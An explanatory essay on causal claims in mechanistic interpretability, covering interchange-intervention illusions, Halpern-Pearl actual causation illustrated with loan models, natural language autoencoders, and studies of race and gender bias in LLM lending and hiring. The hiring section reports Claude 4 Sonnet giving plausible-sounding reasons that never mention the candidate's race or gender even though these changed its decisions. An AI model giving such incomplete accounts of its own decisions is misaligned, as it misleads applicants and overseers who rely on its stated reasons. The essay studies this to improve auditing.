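Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can also produce false matches. They look for two directions that the model does not connect, one that separates inputs by some property and one that changes the output. A parasite feature joins them, so copying the property changes the output. Unlike in the debt example, neither direction has to be silent or unreadable.

Suppose the first number in an activation separates names more typical of Black Americans (−1) from names more typical of White Americans (1), and the second number is a credit reading that equals the approval margin. Two rejected applicants have activations (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Replacing the first activation's component along (1, 1)/√2 with the second's gives (0, 0.5), and the model approves the first applicant. The margin doesn't depend on the first number, so the edit wrongly suggests that race matters.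 Checking that the new credit reading lies in the natural range would not expose the problem, because 0.5 is an ordinary value. Copying the whole activation would expose it, because the margin then stays at −0.5.

Sutter and colleagues used alignment maps that rotate the activation and then apply a linear function to only two of its coordinates. They tested these maps in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had thought such searches were safer.

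In Pythia-1B, researchers trained an edit to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the woman" would take "are". The edit worked well at several layers, whereas rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. But the unedited model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman", so a simpler check would show that it does not use gender to choose the verb's number.

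The more worrying case involves Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A published benchmark had suggested that the model might use a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this change reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

Several results suggest that the model was not using this feature to carry. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb number agreement, which is a real feature, the two corresponding directions lined up. Sutter and colleagues could also train the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, although carrying the one only ever changes an answer by 10.

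Finally, they deleted the two dimensions the edit used, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than that spread, so the model may rely on these dimensions a little, and backup components could be masking a larger role. Still, the results together are good evidence that the edit succeeded without finding the model's method of addition.

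Sutter and colleagues consider the gender example harmless because nobody would propose it as an account of English grammar. The carry example could harm research because it supports an algorithm that people already find plausible. They also proved that a reversible linear map can join two such directions whenever the groups are far enough apart relative to the variation within each, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They regard the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case.

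### What each kind of evidence can identify

This problem is formally called identification. Evidence identifies a claim if, under stated assumptions, it rules out competing claims. Joshi and colleagues compare it to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, if every test application has the same loan amount, no experiment on those applications can distinguish "the income was too low" from "the loan was too large for the income".

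They use Pearl's three categories, which he arranges as the rungs of a ladder, to set out what common kinds of evidence support:

| Evidence | Rung | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An SAE's dictionary | Association | These features can rebuild the activations | Whether another dictionary would do as well |
| A label that predicts when a feature is active | Association | The label fits the feature's activity on new text | Whether the feature affects the output in that role |
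| Ablating a group of components | Intervention | This edit changes behavior on the tested prompts | Whether another group would explain it equally well |
| Changing an activation on one prompt | Counterfactual | This edit would have changed this output | Whether the result holds for other inputs |

Moving up the ladder doesn't solve the identification problem. Editing the illusory direction in GPT-2 and the carry feature in Llama changed the models' outputs on individual prompts, but it was unclear what the edited numbers represented and whether the models normally used them that way.

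Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are measuring, the edits they allow, and the set of explanations that fit their evidence equally well. They also recommend methods with mathematical guarantees. One trains an SAE on pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts and, under its assumptions, recovers those concepts up to order and scale. Like concept erasure, it cannot separate concepts that always change together in the data.

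Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on what researchers should disclose. They argue that a high score on a test cannot replace a statement of the assumptions that make the test informative. These are the main assumptions they list:

| Method | What researchers assume |
|---|---|
| Copying activations between runs | The chosen components include every relevant route; the edit opens no silent route; the output measure captures the behavior in question |
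| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary matches the model's own features; each feature has one meaning and does not split into simpler ones; no relevant feature is missing |
| Causal abstraction | The match between algorithm and network holds under intervention; the search found a real match, not one it created |
| Probing followed by ablation | The concept occupies a small part of the activation; the ablation removes all of it; the change in output is due to the concept |

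Some of these assumptions have already failed in tests. Leask and colleagues (2025), cited by Lin and Liu, found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A lender using the smaller SAE might have no feature for a property that influenced the decision.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers of their own choosing to show that papers rarely disclose their identification assumptions. None had a section on these assumptions. Five treated a test score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three did so partly. The two that did distinguish them, one by Makelov and colleagues and one by Canby and colleagues, were critiques of existing methods.

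A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. That result means very little, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section could not appear. The coders also often disagreed on how to classify what the abstracts disclosed. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a test score for assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. The audits show that the problem occurs in prominent work, but they can't establish how common it is.

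Lin and Liu propose five rules for papers:

- Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy for identifying the cause.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
- For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
- Discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the assumptions failed.

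One assumption behind the claim that a debt direction caused a denial is that the edit did not activate a normally silent pathway. The researcher could test this by copying in the whole activation from a matched low-debt application. If that left the denial in place, but copying only the component along the debt direction reversed it, the researcher could conclude only that this edit can reverse the denial, not that debt caused it.

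Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is a kind of engineering, which needs working tools more than causal proof. They reply that researchers who make no causal claims can describe their results and skip the rules. They also acknowledge that the required section could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check whether the assumptions are substantive. In the mistaken account of addition in Llama, an explicit claim that the model uses the carry feature would have given reviewers an obvious reason to ask for the deletion test, though a list of assumptions would not have prevented the mistake.

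## When removing something changes a decision, was it the reason?

Suppose an intervention removes only an applicant's high debt from the model's internal state, opens no unusual pathway, and leads the model to approve a loan it had denied. People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether the debt explains the denial.

### What would count as an explanation?

If removing something changes a decision, it largely counts as the reason on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an explanation's content as a set of claims about what would happen if someone altered the state being explained. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote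 in 1748 that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. Courts apply much the same idea in the but-for test, including in some discrimination cases. This kind of explanation also suits a loan applicant who hopes to be approved next year and needs to know what to change.

A stricter view requires the factor to be sufficient as well as necessary. If an applicant barely misses the threshold, removing almost any small penalty will reverse the denial, but it seems odd to call that penalty the explanation when larger ones lowered the score more. Copying experiments often have the opposite problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that these experiments show a component is sufficient to change the output, but researchers then describe it as "the" mechanism, which implies that the model needed it.

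Many philosophers of science also want to know the steps between cause and outcome. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce the thing being explained. The steps matter because different procedures can give the same result. One model might subtract points for debt, while another compares debt with income. Removing the debt could reverse the same denial in both, but only the second model would be more lenient towards a high earner with the same debt. Someone who knew only the effect of removing the debt couldn't predict how either model would treat that applicant.

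The most cautious position is that a removal effect shows only that the decision is sensitive to what was removed. Joshi and colleagues take a similar view of ablations. They classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half used wording that could be read as going beyond the evidence. That figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, which the researchers who used them may not have intended. Some interpretability researchers would rather set the question aside and judge methods by whether they help with practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to real use only if the test rules out other explanations of the model that would also pass it.

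For a single application, though, even the cautious position includes a but-for claim. If the edit is clean, "this denial is sensitive to debt" means that the model would have approved the application without the debt. People can still dispute whether passing the but-for test makes something a reason. Some simple cases show that a reason can fail the test and that something other than a reason can pass it.

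### A denial with two sufficient reasons

Take a model that looks at two problems, a short credit history (h) and high debt (d), each either present (1) or absent (0). It computes

score = 1 − 2·max(h, d)

and denies the loan if the score is below 0. One applicant has both problems.

| Change | h | d | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 | Deny |
| Remove the short history | 0 | 1 | −1 | Deny |
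| Remove the high debt | 1 | 0 | −1 | Deny |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 1 | Approve |

When an application has two problems that are each enough for denial, neither passes the but-for test, because removing one leaves the other. A researcher who removed one factor at a time would therefore find no reason for the denial, even though there were two. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The two separate grounds for denial are in the application itself, whereas redundancy inside a network means that the model stores one fact twice.

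Halpern and Pearl wanted a definition of "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event, that would handle such cases. Their idea is that an outcome may depend on its cause only under certain circumstances. Slightly simplified, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Someone could hold certain other variables fixed so that changing the event would remove the outcome. With the event left as it was, the outcome must still occur when any of those variables take the same fixed values.
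3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

To test the short history, we can hold debt at 0. The model then denies the applicant with the short history and approves the applicant without it, so the short history is an actual cause. By the same argument, so is the debt. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match that would have been enough to burn down a forest, and they count both matches as causes.

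However, pretending that the applicant had no debt is a large departure from the facts. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be fixed only at their actual values. The applicant's debt was high, and if it stays high, removing the short history does not change the denial. Only changing both problems does, so the cause is the pair, and each problem is only part of a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses a related measure of responsibility, which gives each member of such a pair a share of 1/2. Shapley values, a common way to divide an effect among several factors, would also split this one equally.

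The newer definition is more useful to our applicant. If the model denied loans only when both problems were present, each problem would be a cause by itself under either definition, and fixing one would be enough. The older definition lists the same causes for the original model, where the applicant could pay off the debt and still be denied. Halpern thinks both definitions have merit here, since people do tend to call each match a cause of the fire.

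Both definitions depend on which variables the researcher includes. Halpern shows this by adding variables to a model of a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. In the loan model, suppose we add a variable that is 1 when the applicant has high debt but no short history, and the model denies the loan if either this variable or h is 1. Every applicant gets the same decision as before. But our applicant has both problems, so the new variable is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove the short history, the model now approves the loan, while removing the debt still changes nothing. The short history is now the only cause, and the debt isn't part of any cause.

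Halpern regards this as a strength, because the choice of variables expresses what we care about. For a lender it is also a risk, since someone could make an awkward reason disappear by redescribing the model. In a neural network, a researcher can at least look for such a variable among the activations and test whether later layers use it, though the problems of finding a unique description would apply there too.

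### When one reason gets there first

Sometimes only one of two sufficient reasons is the cause. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires moving towards a house. If fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, many juries would say that A caused the damage. This is called preemption, and the but-for test fails here too, because B would have burned the house down without A.

A loan model could work the same way. Suppose it checks credit history first and runs a debt check only on applicants who pass. Our applicant fails the history check, so the debt check never runs. If we remove the short history, the debt check runs and rejects the applicant instead. Halpern's definition still identifies the short history as the cause, because it lets us hold the debt check at its actual result, which was no rejection, while we remove the short history. The model then approves the applicant. No similar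 arrangement makes the debt a cause, because the model never checked it.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, treats backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption inside a network. He says that simple ablation would find the main component but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is incomplete, because a perfect backup would hide the main component as well. Halpern's definition suggests instead removing the main component while holding the backups at their values from the original run. This measures what the main component contributed before anything replaced it. But it also puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself, so the researcher would still have to check for unusual pathways.

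Mueller recommends testing what happens when a factor is added, as well as when it is removed. Giving a short history to an applicant with neither problem would lead to a denial, so a short history is sufficient. But giving that applicant high debt instead would also lead to a denial, even in the model whose debt check never ran for our applicant. Adding factors identifies sufficient reasons that removal misses, but doesn't show which of them the model acted on.

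He also suggests removing factors in groups. This is feasible for the text of an application. The mortgage forms in Tripathy and Buckmann's study had six entries, so a researcher could test all 63 possible groups. With thousands of internal features, there are far too many groups to test, and any practical search could miss some.

In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model of several components that were each fully sufficient at the same moment. He thought that the effects of separate components usually add up, so removing any one of them would make a measurable difference. That makes overdetermined margins less likely, but not overdetermined decisions. Suppose the loan model computes

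score = 1 − 2h − 2d

Our applicant scores −3. Removing either problem raises the score to −1, which is still a denial, and removing both raises it to 1. The effects are additive, yet each problem alone is enough to deny the loan. The same may be true of any applicant far below the threshold. Here we can detect both reasons from the change in the margin, but neither from the flip rate. In the model that used the maximum, even the margin did not change.

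### Following the steps

Preemption seems to support those who want an account of the steps, since we couldn't say which problem caused the denial without knowing which check ran. But tracing the steps can also mislead. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he didn't survive because of the boulder.

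Suppose a loan model takes 2 points off for high debt, and that high debt also switches on an offset, o, which adds 2 points back:

score = 1 − 2d + 2o, where o = d

An applicant with high debt scores 1, and the model approves. Without the offset the score would be −1, so the approval depends on the offset, and the offset depends on the debt. But removing the debt also removes the offset, and the score is still 1. The approval therefore doesn't depend on the debt, even though each link is real. A diagram of the network with arrows from debt to offset and from offset to decision could lead readers to think it does, unless someone also tested whether removing the debt changes the decision.

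Testing only effects on the final output can miss parts of how a model works, as Mueller shows with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a feature that helps it continue numbered lists, but their diagram showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller searched for other features that changed its activity. He found detectors for particular numbers, which fed into detectors for number sequences and then for increasing sequences. These features explain how the model recognises a list, but the earlier method left them out because it looked for effects on the answer.

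How many steps an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Williams and colleagues argue that no level of description is uniquely correct, just as a biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. More detail doesn't always help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Carl Craver, a leading advocate of mechanistic explanation, accepts that a complete account would often be unwieldy and that there are good practical reasons to omit details. A lender needs little more than the step where the model combines debt and income to tell a rejected applicant whether debt counted on its own or relative to income.

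### Conditions that every decision needs

The but-for test can also count too many things as reasons. Suppose a researcher removes a model's ability to read numbers, and the model then approves everyone. The test would count that ability as a reason for every earlier denial, since the model would have approved those applicants without it, but nobody would accept it as the reason for a denial.

Halpern and Pearl's definition does not exclude oxygen as a cause of a fire. Anything that passes the but-for test counts as an actual cause if it is one of the variables whose behavior the researcher is modelling. The definition leaves the researcher to decide what to take for granted. In most forest fires, we take oxygen for granted and ask about the match, but in a study of fires on Mount Everest, oxygen might well count as a cause.

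*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) describes another approach that adds information about what is normal. In Halpern's version, something counts as a cause only if the alternative situation that reveals it is at least as normal as what really happened. A mortgage model that can't read numbers is much less normal than one that can, so number reading doesn't count as a cause. This agrees with common sense, but it relies on a judgement about normality that no experiment on the network can supply. If having no debt is unusual, the rule might also exclude an ordinary amount of debt as a cause, even when the decision depended on it.

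The usual remedy is to ask a contrastive question, such as why the model denied this applicant and approved that one, rather than just why it denied this one. The model read the numbers on both applications, so reading numbers cannot explain the difference. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) includes the contrast in its definition of cause, using the form "X being x rather than x′ caused this outcome rather than that one". In an ablation, x′ is the reference value, which a contrastive question specifies and a claim about removal alone does not.

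The answer depends on the comparison. Suppose a model computes

score = income − debt − 2

with both figures in tens of thousands of dollars, and denies below 0.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | −1 | Deny |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| Carla | 6 | 3 | 1 | Approve |

Ana's debt explains why the model denied her and approved Ben, while her income explains why it denied her and approved Carla. Both explanations are true, so a lender that could choose the comparison after seeing the results could choose which reason to give. Setting a rule for the comparison in advance, such as using the most similar approved applicant, would at least prevent that.

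Comparing two applicants can also miss a reason that applies to both. If a model takes points off for living in a certain county, and both applicants live there, the comparison won't reveal the penalty. To find it, someone would have to suspect the county and then compare applicants from different counties.

An instruction to the model can be a background condition in one comparison and the reason in another. If a lender tells a model to be strict and the model denies Ana, the instruction doesn't explain why Ben did better, because it was the same for everyone. But if another lender gives the same model a milder instruction and it approves her, the instruction explains why the two lenders' decisions differed. A causal test can't determine which comparison Ana is entitled to.

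### One applicant and the average

An average effect can hide the cases that people want explained. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have an existing loan, which a model treats as a burden for some applicants and as a sign of reliable repayment for others. The model denies 400 of them. When a researcher removes the existing loan from every application, 60 denials become approvals and 40 approvals become denials. The removal changes the decision for 100 people, but the approval rate rises only from 60% to 62%, so reporting just the average effect would suggest that existing loans hardly matter.

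Pearl's probability of necessity describes the rejected applicants directly. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives the formula as

PN = P(Y without X = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Here X = 1 means that the factor is present, and Y = 1 means that the model denied the loan. PN is the share of denied applicants with the factor whom the model would have approved without it. In the example, PN is 60/400, or 15%. The probability of sufficiency is the share of approved applicants without the factor whom the model would have denied if they had it.

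A third quantity, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), is calculated over the whole population. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen individual is a "responder", for whom the outcome occurs with the factor but not without it. In this example, it is 60/1,000, or 6%.

If researchers could not test the same applicant with and without the loan, as in a drug trial where each patient is tested only one way, they would know only the two denial rates, 40% with the loan and 38% without. The PNS could then be anywhere from 2% to 40%. It would be 2% if removing the loan never caused a denial, and 40% if removing it reversed all 400 denials and caused the model to deny 380 other applicants. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that such a range can shrink to a single value under further assumptions,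 such as that the factor only works in one direction. That assumption would give 2% here, a third of the true figure.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, someone with access to it can directly count the cases in which removing something changes the decision. The result for each applicant is yes or no, so a lender has little reason to tell someone that existing loans matter in 15% of denials when it could test that person's own application.

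The probability of necessity (PN) can still mislead when either of two reasons is enough for a decision. Suppose the model that denies anyone with a short history or high debt rejects 200 applicants with high debt. If 100 of them also have a short history, removing the debt would get only the other 100 approved, so PN is 50%. If 180 also have a short history, PN falls to 10%. The model follows the same rule in both groups, but its denials seem to depend much less on debt in the second because more applicants also have a short history. The probability of sufficiency is 100% in both groups, since adding high debt to any approved applicant leads to a denial. A low probability of necessity with a high probability of sufficiency is therefore a good sign that other reasons would often produce the same decision without the one under test.

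### Are the words themselves tested?

So far we have assumed that "the debt feature" really stands for debt. Williams and colleagues recommend separating a representation's vehicle, the numbers inside the model, from its content, whatever those numbers stand for. An intervention changes the vehicle, but giving a reason for the decision requires knowing the content. Even a flawless ablation can therefore lead to a false explanation if someone has mislabeled the feature.

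The usual test of an SAE feature's label is whether it predicts when the feature is active. As Šekrst and Geld note, a label that passes this test may still describe something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature does.

They are more concerned about a newer method, which produces the words automatically. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders. One copy of a language model receives an activation h and writes a short description of it in English. A second, shortened copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version ĥ as close as possible to the original, by minimising

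‖h − ĥ‖²

The descriptions contained enough information to recover about 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. They read like accounts of what the model was thinking.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score tests whether a description picks out the right activation, not whether it correctly says what the activation does. They imagine a two-part description of a state. The first part lists words that trigger it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the second network to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. A description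 of a loan model might likewise say that a state is active on large debts and that the model is judging whether the applicant can afford the loan, and it could score very well even if the second claim were invented.

The Anthropic researchers' measurements give this argument some support. Removing true claims from the descriptions increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the score rewards closeness instead of truth. But the trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the input text. Nobody tested claims about what a state does, so Šekrst and Geld's conclusion about those claims rests only on how the scoring works.

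They contrast this with an earlier experiment at Anthropic, in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contribute to which others, showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". They could use the feature's label to predict how the model would behave, and that prediction could have failed.

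This standard has limits too. The features came from a replacement model trained to imitate the original, although the changed answer came from the original. Šekrst and Geld also point out that an internal state active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might stand for Texas, for that group of cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. The California swap fits "Texas" best, because it produced another state's capital. A further check would be to ask for the state's governor, since the same swap should then produce the governor of California.

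The Anthropic researchers also used steering to test the descriptions. In one case, the descriptions indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about the model, but they say the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They propose extending the procedure to claims about what a state does. If editing such a claim leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged, the score doesn't support the claim. Otherwise, the researcher can steer with the difference and see whether the model behaves as it would if the edited claim were true.

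Even then, several labels for an internal state may predict the same behaviour. When the researchers edited a description to say that even numbers would be penalised instead of rewarded, the model's answers changed accordingly. They took this as evidence of a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

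To tell such labels apart, researchers need a case where they predict different results. In the mortgage task, the model answers A to approve and B to deny, so a feature labelled "this applicant is too risky" might really be a tendency to write the letter B. Ablating it would reverse denials in either case. The researcher could swap the letters in the instructions, so that A means deny, and ablate the feature again. If the feature represents risk, removing it should now make B more likely. If it only favours the letter B, removing it should make A more likely, as before, and the lender would be wrong to tell applicants that they were denied because they were too risky.

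## What have these tests found in models that decide on loans and job applicants?

Most published tests on lending and hiring models concern race or gender. Researchers can vary either by changing only the name on an application, and the law prohibits lenders and employers from discriminating on these grounds. There is far less evidence on whether debt, income or credit score led to a denial, which is what a rejected applicant usually wants to know.

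### Mortgage decisions that barely depended on the name

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, released in May 2026, is the most detailed test on a lending task. They varied the applicants' names (15 typical of Black Americans and 15 typical of White Americans), incomes ($40,000 to $150,000) and loan amounts ($200,000 to $1 million). Gemma-3-12B approved more applicants as credit scores rose, so it was at least responding to information a human underwriter would use.

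The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The two versions of an application received different decisions in only 22 of 1,500 pairs. The model approved only the White-named applicant in 12 of these and only the Black-named applicant in 10, a difference well within chance (p = 0.83). The average margins were also about the same for both groups.

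The name changed the decision in those 22 pairs, because nothing else on the application differed. But the reversals went both ways in almost equal numbers, so they look more like effects of particular names in close cases than a preference for one group. Swapping one White-associated name for another would show how many reversals happen when the implied race stays the same.

The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the model's first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann think the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it. But the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so most of its growth between those layers matched a general growth in the activations. The final drop may come from a rescaling step that the software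 library they used normally applies before returning the last layer's activations. This step could shrink the difference along with the activations themselves.

The researchers tested whether this difference could affect decisions, using 100 pairs in which the model had approved 32 White-named and 31 Black-named applicants. They added the average difference to the activations at one layer at a time, multiplied by factors from 5 to 40. At layers 18 to 24, the largest shift towards Black-associated names turned almost all of the 32 approvals of White-named applicants into denials. The same shift had little effect in early or late layers. Shifting the activations for rejected Black-named applicants towards White-associated names reversed few denials.

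Tripathy and Buckmann regard this asymmetry as a hidden directional bias. However, the flip rates would differ even if the model responded equally in both directions, as long as the denials were further from the threshold than the approvals. Comparing the changes in margin would avoid this problem.

Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two groups alike, but steering was most effective on Black-named applicants, the opposite of Gemma's asymmetry. If both models had absorbed the same prejudice from their training text, we would expect the same asymmetry in both. Llama-3.1-8B showed no gap in approvals either, but steering made its output incoherent. At the layers where steering had an effect, the letters A and B together had less than half of the probability, although the instructions allowed no other answer.

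### Was it race that moved the decisions?

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals. This is good evidence that the original difference reflected more than a change of name. It is weaker evidence that the direction has a special influence on decisions, because multiplying a shorter vector by 40 also produces a smaller intervention.

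A fairer control would scale the same-race vectors to the race vector's length and also test random directions of that length. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) included a random-direction control in its tests of language models that grade other models' answers. At every layer, steering along a direction associated with biased grading shifted the scores at least ten times as much as steering along a random direction of equal length.

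Vector length also affects another mortgage experiment. Tripathy and Buckmann took the race differences from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, where steering works well. The difference from layer 46 reversed every approval when multiplied by only 10. They conclude that the late layers still carry a racial signal that matters for decisions, not just accumulated noise. But the late-layer vectors are much longer than the one from layer 24, so multiplying each by 10 produces changes of very different sizes. The result shows that layer 24 responds to the late-layer vector, but not that this vector carries a stronger signal relative to its length.

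Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for race features with SAEs at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they estimated how much its activity differed between Black-associated and White-associated names, after accounting for credit score, income and the other entries. The features with the largest differences had no apparent connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features was too small.

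*The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, makes the first explanation more plausible. It used SAE features to predict whether a model would give a response that the study classes as resistance. It scored the predictions by how often they ranked a randomly chosen case of resistance above a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In Gemma, the best single feature scored 0.66, all active features together scored 0.79, and the full activation scored 0.83, which suggests that the signal was spread across many features and that the SAE lost part of it.

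Tripathy and Buckmann may also have searched in the wrong place. They measured the racial difference at the last token, and if they searched for features only there, they would have missed any that were active only on the name. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found this problem to be common.

### What could sway the model and what decided the cases

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses information about race without discarding it, and that this information can still affect decisions. If so, a lender that checks only approval rates could miss a weakness that appears under other conditions. Tripathy and Buckmann also report that changing the instructions, or retraining a very small part of the model, can produce a racial gap in approvals. This is a good reason to retest a model after any such change, but it doesn't show that the model already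 had a suppressed bias. A model that can tell the names apart could also learn a new bias.

The steering results may show only what could change the model's decisions, not what determined them for these applications. The smallest steering change in the study was 5 times the average difference between the groups, and the largest was 40 times that difference, or about 40% of the size of the activation. These changes are far outside the natural range, so the reversals are weak evidence that the natural difference affected any decision.

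The study also includes a test at natural size, which changes only the name in the text. This altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, with no clear preference for either group. It seems to me much better evidence than the steering for explaining the denials the model actually issued.

The name test cannot rule out suppression, though. Some components might lower the margin for Black-associated names while others raise it back. Tripathy and Buckmann leave the mechanism to later research, but researchers could test their account by giving the model the Black-associated name while holding the components suspected of suppressing race at the values they had with the White-associated name. If those components normally cancel a racial penalty, a gap in the margins should appear. If no such components can be found, the simpler explanation is that the model represents race but makes little use of it in this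 task.

Several cheaper tests would help as well:

- Steer at 1 times the difference, and report changes in the margin as well as flips.
- Copy the value along the race direction from one application into its matched partner, then copy the whole activation and compare the results.
- Swap the letters A and B, since the version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved every application, apparently because it preferred the letter A.

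### Credit tasks where race changed the answer

In an earlier study of mortgage lending, models did treat Black applicants worse than white applicants on average. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, told five open-weight models that a Black or a white man had walked into a bank for a loan, and gave his credit score. The models had to decide whether to approve the loan or what interest rate to offer. Mistral 7B, for example, generally offered Black applicants higher rates at credit scores below 600, but the gap shrank above 650.

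These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the simple prompts stated race outright. Either fact might explain why the results differ from those for Gemma. Cook and Kazinnik then added a control vector, a steering vector meant to counteract the influence of race. It reduced the gap in loan terms by about a third on average, and by 70% in the most biased cases.

Other research on finance has used similar tools without testing what drives a loan decision. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) copied activations between runs of GPT-2 small to find the attention heads that help it spot possible violations of fair-lending law. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) used SAE features to flag biased wording in loan files. Their system flagged a sentence that called a single mother with irregular income high-risk, which shows only that the features are associated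 with such wording. They also steered a credit-risk feature, which improved the model's ratings of financial news, but neither result shows whether the same features would affect a loan approval.

### Hiring decisions under realistic instructions

The evidence on hiring is stronger in one respect, because candidates' names had a clear effect on the models' decisions that researchers could then try to remove. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked eight models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed the names and pronouns to suggest different races and genders. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

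With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less. The gap grew when the prompts included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Mistral Small 24B it rose from 2 points to 11, and the largest gaps in the study reached 12. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

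The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. In one example, it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. It noted a military and government background and a dated résumé format for both, but treated these as minor concerns for her and as reasons to reject him. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a reader would notice the omission only by comparing the two.

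Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open-weight models. They found a race direction and a gender direction by comparing average activations on a separate set of short, artificial decision prompts. For each direction u, they calculated the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions and moved every activation to it:

h ← h − (u·h − b)u

They did this at every token and layer. The method is a form of concept erasure that uses the midpoint as its reference value. Setting the positions to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, the racial and gender gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

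The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. Models had favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks consider the edit's success their best evidence that the models inferred race from the college. Their conclusion assumes that the edit removed only race, not prestige or another property of the colleges.

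The side effects differed between models. The table shows interview rates in the realistic setting and the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
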